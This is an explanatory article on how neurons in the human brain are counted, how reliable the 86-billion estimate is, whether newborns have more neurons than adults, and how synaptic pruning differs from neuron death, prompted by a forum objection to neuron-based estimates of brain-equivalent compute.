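# Neuron Counts and Brain Capability: Neuron Loss, Synaptic Pruning and Estimates of Brain-Equivalent Compute

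## What is counted when someone counts the neurons in a brain?

A neuron count is the total number of neurons, the cells that carry signals, in a brain or in one region of it. The usual figure for an adult human is 86 billion. Neuroscientists use such counts to compare species, on the assumption that more neurons allow more complex behaviour. Some people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) use them as a first step towards estimating brain-equivalent compute, which is enough computing power to match what a human brain can do. They multiply the number of neurons by the number of connections each one has and by how often those connections carry a signal, then treat the product as a number of arithmetic operations per second.

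One objection to this use of neuron counts comes from a comment on the online forum LessWrong, on the post "Why AI may not foom" ("foom" is slang for explosive self-improvement by an AI). The commenter remarked, as a side point, that neuron density and brain power do not correlate in a strictly linear way. To illustrate synaptic pruning, the commenter cited the abstract of a 2007 study in which adults had on average 41% fewer neurons than newborns in one part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Adults can do far more than newborns, so a neuron count looks like a poor guide to what a brain can do.

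The commenter wrote about density, cited a study of counts, and described it with a term that applies to synapses. These are three different quantities, and distinguishing them requires a little anatomy.

A neuron has a cell body, which contains a nucleus with the cell's DNA. Branching extensions called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a single long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away. The junction where an axon passes its signal to another neuron is a synapse, and one neuron can have thousands of them. (Anatomists also use the word "nucleus" for a cluster of neurons deep in the brain. The 2007 study concerned a nucleus in this sense, the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus, which exchanges signals with the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead.)

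Neurons share the brain with blood vessel cells and with glia, which insulate axons, supply neurons with nutrients and remove their waste. Textbooks long gave a ratio of ten glia to every neuron. *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009) reported 86.1 billion neurons and 84.6 billion other cells in the human brain. Von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016) reviewed 150 years of cell counting in *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells in the human brain* and concluded that the microscope evidence had always supported a ratio of about one to one. The mix varies a lot across the brain. Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026) classified 31% of the cells in a patch of human temporal cortex, at the side of the head, as neurons, 44% as glia and 25% as vessel cells in *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse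 primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*. Anyone who counts neurons therefore has to find the cells and identify which ones are neurons.

Neuron density is the number of neurons per unit volume of tissue. If a piece of brain doubles in volume without gaining or losing neurons, its density halves. A denser region can also have fewer neurons than a less dense one, as figures for men's brains in Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex*, show. The cortex of the occipital lobe, at the back of the head, has about 67 million neurons per cubic centimetre, while that of the frontal lobe has only 37 million. But the frontal lobe has 7.8 billion neurons and the occipital lobe has 4.2 billion, because the frontal lobe's cortex has more than three times the volume.

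Synapse count is a separate measure from neuron count. Synaptic pruning removes synapses during development but usually leaves the neurons on both sides alive, so a heavily pruned region can keep all its neurons. A drop in neuron count is therefore a sign of something other than pruning.

The objection also has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is that capability is not proportional to neuron count, so twice the neurons need not mean twice the ability. "Not strictly linear" means only this, and hardly anyone would dispute it. A stronger version is that capability does not always rise with the count, so a brain can get better while losing neurons. The thalamus result, if it stands, looks like an example. The strongest version is that the two are unrelated, so a brain's neuron count is no help in predicting what it can do. Evidence for one version may not support a stronger one. For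 example, height is not proportional to age, and people shrink a little when they are old, but a child's age is still a good guide to the child's height.

### Counting in slices

Nobody can count 86 billion cells one at a time, so every method counts a few hundred or a few thousand and multiplies up. The older methods work on slices of preserved tissue under a microscope. Their basic trouble is the knife: a cell nucleus that straddles a cut turns up in two neighbouring slices, and the observer counts it twice. Repetto, Monti and colleagues (2016), in *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis in Central Nervous System Diseases*, describe the classic repair, Abercrombie's correction, which multiplies the raw count by

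M / (L + M)

where M is the thickness of the slice and L the average length of a nucleus. With nuclei 10 micrometres long and slices 10 micrometres thick, the formula throws out half the raw count. With slices 40 micrometres thick it throws out a fifth. It gives the right answer only if the observer has the size, shape and orientation of the nuclei about right.

Stereology, which has largely displaced this method for estimating totals, relies on the sampling plan instead. In one version, the optical fractionator, the researcher cuts the whole region into slices and keeps slices at a regular interval from a random starting point. On each slice, the researcher examines only small squares spaced evenly on a grid. At each square, the researcher focuses the microscope down through the tissue and counts a cell only if it first comes into focus within a set depth, so each cell has one chance of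 being counted. Dividing the count by the fraction of tissue examined gives the estimated total.

Walløe and colleagues applied this to the cerebrum, the brain without the cerebellum and brainstem, of four Danes aged 62 to 71. In one case they sampled 0.5% of the slices, 0.002% of the area of those slices and 38% of their thickness, and counted 325 neurons:

325 / (0.005 × 0.00002 × 0.38) ≈ 8.6 billion

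Doubled for the two hemispheres, that gives the 17 billion neurons they report. Each neuron that somebody actually saw stands for about 53 million.

Because the multiplier is so large, small errors matter. Tissue shrinks during processing, sometimes unevenly through the thickness of a slice. The researcher has to decide where a region ends, which is harder for a nucleus buried in the thalamus than for the cerebellum. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues point out that getting a representative sample of a large and uneven structure is also hard. Another version of the method measures density in the sampled boxes and multiplies it by the volume of the region, so an error in the volume produces a proportional error in the count. Laboratories using the same stereological technique on the same structure in the same species have sometimes published totals that differ by a factor of two or three.

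### Counting in suspension

The other main method is to dissolve the brain instead of slicing it. Sampling is difficult because cells are crowded in some places and sparse in others, and a well-stirred liquid removes this problem. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel told her colleague Roberto Lent, at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, that she had a "bold and half crazy" idea for counting neurons but no laboratory to try it in, and he gave her space in his.

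The method, called the isotropic fractionator, relies on the assumption that every brain cell has exactly one nucleus. *The Isotropic Fractionator* (Herculano-Houzel, 2014) describes the protocol. Chemical fixation first toughens the nuclei. The researcher then grinds the tissue by hand in a detergent solution until no specks remain, which breaks up the cell membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. The researcher adds a dye that makes DNA glow blue and enough fluid to bring the suspension to a known volume. After shaking the tube, the researcher takes four small drops and counts the nuclei in a ten-thousandth of a millilitre of each. If the average is 60, there are 600,000 nuclei per millilitre, so a 50-millilitre suspension contains nuclei from 30 million cells.

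This gives the number of cells of all kinds. To count the neurons, the researcher treats another sample with an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons and absent from glia. The researcher then checks at least 500 nuclei to see what share the antibody has stuck to. If the share is 40%, the 30 million cells include 12 million neurons. Azevedo and colleagues took four to six weeks to do this for a whole human brain.

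The method's main weakness is its reliance on NeuN. Several types of neuron lack NeuN, including the Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum, so the method counts them as "non-neuronal". This hardly affects the total, because stereologists estimate that there are about 28 million Purkinje cells, compared with tens of billions of other neurons in the cerebellum. It could matter more when comparing brains of different ages. The mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) notes in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that NeuN levels rise after birth, so a young neuron may be harder to detect than a mature one. Grinding can also burst some nuclei, which lowers the count. Once the tissue is in suspension, there is no way to tell where in it a cell came from, so the count for a particular region depends on how accurately someone cut that region out beforehand.

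In human tissue the two methods have mostly agreed. Herculano-Houzel cites two independent comparisons that gave similar results, and Walløe and colleagues, who work in a stereology laboratory, accept that the fractionator gives reliable totals if the stain identifies the cells correctly. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues tagged more than 13,000 human nuclei one by one in intact tissue and found 2.3 other cells for every neuron in the temporal cortex, close to the 2.6 found in an earlier fractionator study. In whale brains, however, the two methods gave sharply different counts.

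### Where the neurons are

For years the standard figure for the human brain was 100 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that when she and Lent informally surveyed senior neuroscientists in 2007, most believed the number was settled, but none could name its original source. Lent had used the number as the title of a book. In *How many neurons do we have and why does this matter to education?* (IBE-UNESCO), he recalls that a postdoc in his laboratory asked for the evidence, and that a literature search found only rough estimates between 75 and 125 billion.

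Azevedo and colleagues then ran four male brains through the fractionator. The average came to 86.1 billion neurons, distributed in a way that brain mass would not lead anyone to expect:

| Region | Share of brain mass | Neurons | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with the white matter under it | 82% | 16.3 billion | 19% |
| Cerebellum | 10% | 69.0 billion | 80% |
| Thalamus, basal ganglia, midbrain and pons together | 8% | 0.7 billion | under 1% |

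The team left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the autopsies had not cut it at a consistent level.

Four out of five human neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head best known for coordinating movement. Nearly all of them are tiny granule cells. The cortex, which handles most of what people mean by intelligence, has fewer than one in five of the brain's neurons. A whole-brain neuron count is therefore largely a count of cerebellar granule cells, and anyone who uses one to draw conclusions about intelligence needs to state which neurons they mean.

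The thalamus falls in the bottom row of the table, along with several other structures. If everything in that row had lost 41% of its neurons since birth, which nobody has shown, the row would have started with about 1.2 billion neurons and lost about half a billion, equal to some 0.6% of the adult total. The row's true share of the brain's neurons may be somewhat higher, because some brainstem neurons lack NeuN, but Azevedo and colleagues found only 8.4 billion cells of any kind there, about 5% of all the cells in the brain. A small relay like the mediodorsal nucleus can matter a great deal to the regions it serves, but even a drastic loss there would scarcely show in a whole-brain count.

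Other studies give different numbers for the same regions. In a stereological study of 94 Danes, summarised by Walløe and colleagues, the neocortex (nearly all of the cerebral cortex) averaged about 23 billion neurons in men and 19 billion in women, with individuals ranging from 14.7 to 32 billion. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the cortex, with averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion. Stereologists have published figures above 100 billion for the cerebellum, compared with 69 billion from the fractionator. Herculano-Houzel calculates that the stereological estimates for cortex and cerebellum together imply a brain of more than 120 billion neurons. It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from the methods, because the studies used different people's brains and neuron counts can differ between people by a factor of two.

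### How firm is 86 billion?

Goriely's complaint is about sample size. From the mean, spread and range that Azevedo and colleagues published, he reconstructed their four totals: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. He then asked how closely four such numbers pin down the average for men in general. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, here 8.1 / √4, or about 4 billion. For a 95% confidence interval one multiplies this by a factor that grows as the sample shrinks, and for four observations the factor is 3.18. The margin is therefore about 13 billion either way:

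86 ± 13 billion, or roughly 73 to 99 billion

This is an interval for the average, and it assumes that counts follow a bell curve across people. Individual men could fall well outside it.

He found only one other study of the whole human brain, which Lent's group published four years later using the same technique. Its five brains came from women aged 71 to 84 and held between 62 and 72 billion neurons each. The same calculation gives an average of 67 billion and an interval of 61 to 73 billion, which ends about where the men's interval begins. The two studies' results did not match, even though they used the same technique and Lent was a senior author of both.

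Goriely finds none of the possible reasons convincing. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams against 1,509 for the men's, and scaling their count up in proportion would raise it to 78.6 billion. But among the five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons. The second-lightest brain had the most and the second-heaviest had the fewest. He also knows of no evidence that men and women with brains of the same weight differ in neuron number. The women were older, but researchers now think the cortex loses very few neurons in normal ageing. The remaining possibility is undetected differences in how the two teams dissected and processed the tissue, and nobody has measured how large those could be. Goriely concludes that we do not know how many neurons the human brain has.

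In his reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) defends that figure as a measured value that corrected a round number unsupported by measurement, though he recommends caution in using it. On sample size, he stresses how hard post-mortem research on human brains is. He also stresses that the counting method needs markers that are specific to neurons and present in all of them.

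Goriely and Lent disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Only four brains were counted because brains are hard to obtain, but Goriely is right that this difficulty does not narrow the interval around their average. As Lent argues, 86 billion does have better support than the 100 billion it replaced. It remains a reasonable central figure for men, with an uncertainty of 13 billion either way, not including errors in the method itself. Estimates for the average human brain range from about 61 billion, the bottom of the interval for women, to the 120 billion or more that stereology implies, a factor of two.

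## Do people have fewer neurons as adults than at birth?

Adults probably have fewer neurons than newborns in one part of the thalamus, the mediodorsal thalamus (MD). Abitz, Damgaard Nielsen and colleagues (2007), in *Excess of neurons in the human newborn mediodorsal thalamus*, used the optical fractionator to count MD cells in eight newborns and eight adults. The newborns had an average of 11.2 million neurons and the adults had 6.43 million. Abitz and colleagues reported a difference of 41%, although these averages give 43%. They called their result the first demonstration that newborns have more neurons than adults.

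Glial cells, by contrast, increased from 10.6 million to 36.3 million. The MD has about one glial cell per neuron in newborns and between five and six in adults. Its combined count of neurons and glia roughly doubles, from 22 million to 43 million, even though it loses nearly 5 million neurons.

The mediodorsal nucleus (MD) is the second largest complex in the human thalamus and is relatively large in humans compared with apes, according to Nielsen, Abitz and Pakkenberg (2008), in *Neuron and glial cell numbers in the mediodorsal thalamic nucleus*. It receives signals from the amygdala (a structure involved in emotion), from areas of cortex that handle smell and memory, and from the midbrain. It sends signals to several parts of the frontal lobe, many of which send signals back. Most of its neurons are large cells that appear to relay signals to the cortex, while 20 to 40% are small and probably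 inhibit their neighbours. Adults surpass newborns most obviously in planning and self-control, which depend on the prefrontal cortex. Because MD is closely connected to the prefrontal cortex, a loss of neurons there is hard to reconcile with the idea that more neurons mean more ability.

Nobody tested how well these sixteen nuclei worked, though. Adults differ from newborns throughout the brain, including in the cortex that MD connects to, so we can't infer from the counts whether MD itself works better with fewer neurons. The counts do suggest that a brain can become far more capable while one of its parts loses a large share of its neurons.

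### How solid is the thalamus result?

Eight brains in each group is a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation. From the spread that Abitz and colleagues report, one can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two averages:

4.8 ± 1.6 million, or roughly 3.2 to 6.4 million neurons

Even the bottom of that interval would be a loss of more than a quarter.

Newborn brains are hard to work with. Larsen (2017), in *Using the Optical Fractionator to Estimate Total Cell Numbers*, explains that fetal brain tissue is soft and watery, breaks easily and shrinks unpredictably, so measurements of its volume or cell density are unreliable. The optical fractionator doesn't require either measurement, so if the newborn tissue shrank more than the adult tissue, this would not by itself produce a false difference in the counts.

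A more serious worry is that the observers may have confused neurons with glia. Nielsen and colleagues, who worked in the same laboratory on the same nucleus, identified cells by their size and appearance, and wrote that separating the largest glia from the smallest neurons is "not a trivial problem". When a second observer recounted four of their adult brains, the results differed by only 6 to 7%, though immature cells may well be harder to classify. Misidentification could explain the whole difference between newborns and adults only if more than four in ten of the cells counted as neurons in newborns were not neurons.

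Some of the adults were over 80, so neuron loss in old age could explain part of the gap, but probably not much of it. Walløe and colleagues report that the neocortex loses 9.5% of its neurons between the ages of 18 and 93, far less than 41%. Nielsen and colleagues found no relationship between age and neuron number in MD among people aged 30 to 85, though with 17 brains they could easily have missed a modest one.

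Later counts support the adult figure. Nielsen and colleagues found an average of 6.25 million neurons in eight healthy adults, with a range of 5.24 to 7.10 million. Karlsen, Korbo and colleagues, in *A stereological study of the mediodorsal thalamic nucleus in Down syndrome*, found an average of 5.97 million in six older women. Neither team counted newborns, so the studies check only the adult half of the comparison. They are also not independent of the original result, because Bente Pakkenberg, whose Copenhagen laboratory produced it, co-wrote both papers.

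An independent count of neurons in newborns would be useful, because large differences reported in this nucleus have failed to replicate before. Several teams reported that people with schizophrenia had 27 to 40% fewer neurons in MD than other people, but Nielsen and colleagues and several other groups found no significant difference. The nine patients in Nielsen's study had between 3.68 and 9.22 million neurons there, so a team's average could have depended heavily on which patients it included.

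Karlsen and colleagues also counted neurons in this nucleus in four women with Down syndrome, who averaged 3.41 million, 43% fewer than the women without it. Abitz's adults also had 43% fewer neurons than the newborns, but the women with Down syndrome have an intellectual disability. A difference of this size can therefore accompany either more ability or less, depending on how it came about.

### When do the neurons disappear?

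Abitz and colleagues compared different people at two ages, so their data don't show when the loss happens. It could take place in the first few weeks of life or continue for twenty years. The timing matters for the objection because if MD reaches its adult count by a child's first birthday, a toddler and a physicist have the same number of neurons there, and the example covers only the first year of development.

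Studies of monkeys suggest that losses like this come early. In *Elimination of Neurons from the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus of Rhesus Monkeys*, Williams and Rakic (1988) examined another nucleus of the thalamus, the one that relays signals from the eyes to the visual cortex, in 54 monkeys aged from the 48th day of gestation to maturity. The nucleus started with about 2.2 million neurons and lost 800,000 of them, or 36%, over about 50 days in the middle third of gestation. The loss peaked at 800 neurons an hour. By the 105th day, the count had reached the adult level.

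Monkeys in their first month averaged 1.57 million neurons in this nucleus, and older ones averaged 1.42 million, about 10% fewer. The margins of error overlap. So a thalamic nucleus can lose more than a third of its neurons before birth and then few or none between birth and adulthood. Nearly all of the loss came before the nucleus had established its connections with the cortex, and long before the animal had seen anything.

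Parts of the monkey cortex lose neurons after birth. *Postnatal Development of the Perirhinal and Parahippocampal Cortices* reports neuron counts at four ages for two areas near the hippocampus that are important for memory. Newborn macaques had 24% more neurons in one area and 23% more in the other than six-month-olds. The numbers were stable from six months to adulthood. Nobody has counted the neurons in human MD at enough ages to know whether it follows the same pattern, but if it does, it loses neurons in infancy and keeps the rest through the years when people learn to talk, read and reason.

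### How large is the loss?

The difference of 4.8 million neurons is about 0.006% of 86 billion, or one neuron in 18,000. The loss may be twice that, because these figures may cover only one side of the brain. Nielsen and colleagues sampled one hemisphere from each brain and reported the count for that side only. Their average for healthy adults is so close to the 6.43 million in the earlier study that the earlier figures are probably for one side too. If so, a person loses about 9.5 million neurons from both sides, which is 0.011% of the total, or one in 9,000.

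Both numbers are tiny compared with the uncertainty in the brain's total neuron count. Goriely's margin of 13 billion for the average man is more than a thousand times the loss from both sides of MD. So the study cannot support a claim about the total, which depends almost entirely on the cortex and the cerebellum.

### Do babies have the most neurons?

The wider claim has appeared in an online discussion among effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). One participant, writing as a neuroscientist, objected to using neuron counts to judge how much an animal matters morally, arguing that babies have more neurons than any other age group yet constantly need to be told what is right and wrong. Someone replied that this argument was about moral agency, meaning responsibility for one's actions, and had no bearing on how much a creature's interests count, but did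 not dispute the claim about babies' neurons.

The idea that adults have fewer neurons than newborns follows from a common textbook account. According to W. W. Norton's *2.7 Development of the Nervous System*, primates generate almost all their neurons before birth and very few afterwards. If hardly any neurons form after birth and some die, the count must be highest in newborns.

The neocortex shows little sign of such a fall. Walløe and colleagues give an average of 20 billion neurons at term, compared with adult averages of 19 billion in women and 23 billion in men. These are all stereological estimates. The fractionator gives a lower figure of 16.3 billion for the adult cortex, and comparing that with the newborns' 20 billion would suggest an 18% loss that might come entirely from the change of method. Adults also vary so much that a real gain or loss of 10% during childhood could easily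 go unnoticed.

The textbook account fails for the cerebellum. Walløe and colleagues report that Kiessling and colleagues counted cells in the cerebella of 14 children who had died between the first day of life and the age of 11 months. Each half of the cerebellum had 5.9 billion granule cells at one month and 37.6 billion at 10 to 11 months, so about 85% of the later total had formed after birth.

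The Purkinje cell counts make it less likely that the researchers simply missed granule cells in the youngest brains. A general failure to sample the young tissue properly should have lowered both counts, but the Purkinje count hardly changed, going from 12.1 million per half of the cerebellum at one month to 13.9 million at 10 to 11 months. *Delineation of Subregions in the Early Postnatal Human Cerebellum* reports an average of 13 million across the infants, within the range of 11.2 to 15.3 million that other researchers had found in adults. The number of granule cells per Purkinje cell, however, rose from 485 to about 2,700.

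Doubling the figures for the cerebellum to cover both halves allows a comparison with the other regions:

| Region | Around birth | At 10 to 11 months | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediodorsal thalamus, probably one side | 11.2 million | no count | 6.43 million |
| Neocortex | 20 billion | no count | 19 billion (women), 23 billion (men) |
| Cerebellar granule cells | 12 billion (at one month) | 75 billion | about 69 billion (fractionator) or 109 billion (stereology) |

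The rest of the brain has perhaps a billion neurons. A baby at one month therefore has something like

20 + 12 + 1 = 33 billion neurons

which is well under half of the adult's 86 billion. It is also only about half of 61 billion, the lowest plausible average for women in the fractionator studies. For newborns to have as many neurons as adults do, their cerebella would need more than 60 billion granule cells, five times what Kiessling and colleagues found at one month.

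The cerebellum gains far more neurons than the thalamus loses. Between one month and 10 or 11 months, the cerebellum adds about 63 billion granule cells, or more than 200 million a day. At that rate, it takes about half an hour to add as many neurons as one side of the thalamus's mediodorsal nucleus (MD) loses between birth and adulthood.

The answer is less certain for older babies. If the neocortex still has 20 billion neurons at 11 months, adding the cerebellum's 75 billion gives a total of about 96 billion, which is more than the fractionator's average for adults. But the infant count is stereological, and stereological counts for adults total about 130 billion. The total therefore keeps rising after the first birthday if one compares only stereological counts, but may already have peaked if one mixes the two methods. The claim that babies have the most neurons is almost certainly wrong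 for newborns and probably wrong for one-year-olds.

Neuron counts are still a poor measure of how a child develops. The neurons added after birth are overwhelmingly granule cells in the cerebellum, while the neocortex, which handles most of the processing for language and reasoning, has about as many neurons in a newborn as in an adult. The neocortex is a better example for critics of neuron counts than the thalamus, because its count hardly changes during the years when a person's abilities change most.

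### Evidence that disagrees

Stereological figures for the neocortex average over a huge area, and studies of smaller areas have not always agreed with them. Klekamp, Riedel and colleagues (1991), in *Quantitative changes during the postnatal maturation of the human visual cortex*, reported that the visual cortex reached its peak volume eight months after birth and that it lost "a substantial proportion" of its neurons, fastest in the upper and middle layers. Their paper appeared sixteen years before the thalamus study that its authors called the first demonstration of an excess of neurons in newborns.

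Leuba and Kraftsik (1994), in *Changes in volume, surface estimate, three-dimensional shape and total number of neurons*, studied the primary visual cortex in 46 brains, from mid-gestation to the age of 93, and could not demonstrate any decrease in the number of neurons after birth. According to BioNumbers' *Average number of neurons in the primary visual cortex in one hemisphere*, their figures averaged 140 million neurons per hemisphere but ranged from 90 to 200 million. With that much variation between people, a loss of 10 or 20% would be hard to detect, so the study does not rule one out.

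The two teams also described the area's growth differently. Leuba and Kraftsik fitted its volume before adulthood with a logistic curve, which rises to a plateau and so cannot show a peak followed by a fall. Their neuron totals depend on the volume, so this difference may have affected the counts too. The disagreement remains open, but even if Klekamp and colleagues are right, the visual cortex is too small for its losses to outweigh the cerebellum's gains. Losing all 140 million neurons on each side would offset less than 0.5% of the neurons the cerebellum adds.

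Rabinowicz and colleagues placed the main loss before birth. After correcting for the growth of the cortex, they estimated that its neurons reach a maximum at 28 weeks of gestation and then decline by about 70%, to a number that is stable from around birth. Larsen points out that their study did not use stereology, and their estimate is hard to reconcile with the studies that did. If the total fell by 70% to 20 billion, it must have peaked at about 67 billion. But according to Walløe and colleagues, stereologists counted only 7 billion cells of all kinds in the developing neocortex at 22 weeks and 29 billion at term, and Larsen describes a steady rise over that period. The total could grow despite many neurons dying before birth, because new ones may more than replace them, but this would not explain a peak of 67 billion. Even if the estimate is right, a loss that is over by birth would not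 mean that newborns have more neurons than adults.

Other researchers have reported that the cortex gains neurons after birth. *The First Years of Life* (Galinato, 2019), an article for the public-education site BrainFacts, gives an increase of 23 to 30% in the first three months. Its references include a 1999 paper by Shankle and colleagues whose title describes an "approximate doubling" between birth and age six. Doubling 20 billion neurons would give 40 billion, well above the 32 billion in the highest count among 94 Danish adults. A doubling could fit the adult averages only if newborns had about 10 billion, half of what stereologists counted.

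A rise of 25% is less extreme, since it would take the count to 25 billion, which is above the average for either sex but within the adult range. Some gain is also plausible because, as Larsen notes, immature neurons continue to migrate into the prefrontal cortex after birth, though this tails off in early childhood. Migration from elsewhere in the brain would raise the count for the cortex but not for the whole brain.

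Other regions may gain mature neurons for even longer. MindBlog (2018) reproduces the abstract of a stereological study of the amygdala in 52 people aged 2 to 48, 24 of them neurotypical and 28 with autism. In the neurotypical people, mature neurons in two amygdala nuclei increased from childhood to adulthood while immature neurons in a neighbouring nucleus declined, a pattern consistent with immature cells slowly maturing. The people with autism had an excess of amygdala neurons in childhood and then fewer in adulthood. The thalamus result therefore can't reliably predict even whether neuron numbers in other small regions rise or fall.

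The number of neurons can also change a lot between birth and adulthood even if the counts at those two points are similar. Bandeira, Lent and Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *Changing numbers of neuronal and non-neuronal cells underlie postnatal brain growth*, used the isotropic fractionator on 53 rats, from birth to young adulthood. The number of neurons in the cortex more than doubled in the first week, fell by 60 to 70% in the second, and then rose by about 6 million over roughly the next ten days. The adult count did not differ significantly from the count at birth. Nobody knows whether the human neocortex goes through anything similar, and counts at term and in adulthood are not enough to find out. Rats are born with less developed brains, which grow more than sixfold after birth, so the equivalent changes in humans might happen in the womb.

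### Why density falls when neurons survive

The forum commenter who cited the thalamus study was right about neuron density. In the cortex, it falls steeply in infancy, while babies learn to see, grasp and recognise faces. Most of this fall is not caused by neurons dying.

The human brain grows from about 409 grams at term to 1,325 grams in adulthood. Neurons grow longer dendrites and axons, and glia multiply around them. In the neocortex, Walløe and colleagues report 5.5 billion glia at term and 28 to 39 billion in adults. This growth pushes the neurons' cell bodies apart.

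Leuba and Kraftsik found that the primary visual cortex at birth has 83% of its adult thickness but only 40% of its adult surface area. Those figures multiply to 33% of the adult volume, close to the 31% they report. The region reaches its adult size by the end of the first year. If the number of neurons stays the same while the volume grows from 31% to 100%, their density must fall to 31% of what it was. Someone comparing small, equal-sized samples from a newborn and a one-year-old under a microscope would therefore see over two-thirds fewer neurons in the older sample, even if none had died.

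To find the true loss, one has to put the volume back in:

share of neurons surviving = (later density / density at birth) × (later volume / volume at birth)

For the visual cortex with no cell death, this is 0.31 × 3.2, or about 1, so all the neurons survive. If the density had fallen to 20% of its original value, 0.20 × 3.2 = 0.64, so about a third of the neurons would be gone. If a region lost 41% of its neurons while expanding this much, a study of density alone would show a fall of more than 80%.

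We can roughly estimate the change in neuron density for the whole neocortex. The adult volumes that Walløe and colleagues list come to about 475 cubic centimetres, averaged over men and women, which gives 44 million neurons per cubic centimetre. If the neocortex grows in proportion to brain weight, its volume at birth would be about 147 cubic centimetres, and its 20 billion neurons would have a density of 136 million per cubic centimetre. Density therefore falls by two-thirds, even though adults have, if anything, slightly more neurons.

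Most of the fall in neuron density should come early, since the brain reaches about 80% of its adult weight in the first two to three years. Consistent with this, *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* reports only a slight decrease in frontal neuron density between the ages of 2 and 16.

Changes in neuron density can be a very poor guide to changes in neuron number. In the cortex of rats studied by Bandeira and colleagues, density fell throughout the first two weeks of life, although the number of neurons doubled in the first week and fell sharply in the second.

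## How does synaptic pruning differ from the death of neurons?

Pruning removes a synapse but usually leaves the neurons on both sides of it alive, whereas the death of a neuron removes the cell and all its synapses. A fall in the number of neurons, like the one in the mediodorsal thalamus, is therefore evidence of cell death, not pruning. It doesn't show how many synapses the surviving neurons kept.

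A fall in the number of synapses is harder to interpret, because a region can lose synapses through pruning or through the death of the neurons that carried them. To measure pruning, researchers need to know how many synapses each surviving neuron has.

Like the forum commenter, *From Genetic Determinism to Epigenetic Regulation*, a 2026 review of neurodevelopmental disorders, mixes up the two processes. It describes synaptic pruning as "governed by apoptosis", which is the orderly self-destruction of a whole cell.

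### How developing neurons die

The developing brain makes more neurons than it will keep, and many of them die within a short period through programmed cell death. *Electrical activity controls area-specific expression of neuronal apoptosis* describes two waves of death in the rodent cortex. The first peaks around the 14th day of gestation, about a week before birth, and probably selects among cell lineages. The second comes soon after birth and kills up to half of the new neurons.

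Estimates of the later wave vary widely. *Development of spontaneous and sensory evoked network activity in rodent cerebral cortex*, a 2025 review, reports that mice lose 30 to 40% of their cortical neurons between the fourth and eleventh days of life. But *Calcium and activity-dependent signaling in the developing cerebral cortex*, a 2022 review, reports a loss of about 12% for pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory neurons.

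Neurons outside the brain and spinal cord compete to survive. The tissues they connect to release limited amounts of proteins called neurotrophins, and neurons that get too little die. This matches the number of neurons to the size of the tissue they serve.

In the cortex, survival also depends on electrical activity. In recordings from developing cortical neurons in a dish, cells were more likely to survive if they fired often, in bursts and in time with their close neighbours. According to *Modulation of Neocortical Development by Early Neuronal Activity*, blocking neurons' signals with a toxin increases the number that die, both in dishes and in live animals.

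Activity affects the balance inside the cell between proteins that promote death, such as BAX, and proteins that prevent it, such as BCL-2. If BAX outweighs BCL-2, the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, release molecules that trigger the cell's destruction. Enzymes then cut up the cell's proteins, and other cells clear away the remains.

Some types of neuron disappear almost completely. Cajal-Retzius cells help to organise the cortex early in development and then die. *Activity-dependent death of transient Cajal-Retzius neurons is required for functional cortical wiring* reports that when researchers kept some of these cells alive in mice, pyramidal cells in the upper layers of the cortex grew more complex dendrites and more synapses, which upset the balance between excitation and inhibition. The mice had more neurons than normal, but their cortex was wired less well. Activity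 usually helps developing neurons survive, but the Cajal-Retzius cells survived when researchers made them less excitable.

Most neuron death in primates probably happens before birth. In monkeys, the thalamic nucleus that handles vision loses over a third of its neurons in mid-gestation. *Human Cortex Development* (Rabinowicz, De Courten-Myers and colleagues, 1996) estimated a major loss in the human cortex before birth, but the estimate is disputed and based on only nine brains. A textbook chapter filed under Diamond (1999) lists two distinctive features of human brain development: a lack of evidence of neuron loss after birth, and many redundant synapses that persist until the late teens.

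### How the brain removes synapses

Pruning also begins with a surplus. In 1976, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Antoine Danchin proposed that developing neurons make too many synapses and that activity determines which ones last.

The best-studied example is in the visual part of the mouse thalamus, which receives axons from both eyes. On the fourth day after birth, the axons from the two eyes overlap, but by the tenth day they occupy separate areas. The mouse's eyes are still closed at this age, but the retina produces its own bursts of activity, in which neighbouring cells fire together. Synapses that are active at the same time as their neighbours tend to strengthen, while those active at different times weaken and disappear.

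*Region- and Layer-Specific Glutamatergic Synapse Development in the Nascent Cortical Hierarchy*, a 2026 study of mice, describes a later stage in the cortex. When mice are about 12 days old, they open their eyes and begin to explore with their whiskers. These changes drive a protein called PSD95 into the synapses, where it helps them mature. Some synapses grow and become stable, and the brain loses the rest.

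In the standard account, a group of immune proteins called complement labels weak synapses for removal, as it does bacteria and debris. One of these proteins, C1q, starts a chain of reactions in which C4 helps to activate C3, which then attaches to the synapse. Microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, have a receptor that recognises C3, and they engulf the synapses that carry it. Astrocytes, another type of glial cell, also remove synapses, but *(Re)building the nervous system* reports that they use different receptors, MEGF10 and MERTK.

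Synapses can also attract microglia by displaying phosphatidylserine, a fatty molecule that dying cells display too. So pruning and cell death share some mechanisms, which may be one reason people confuse them.

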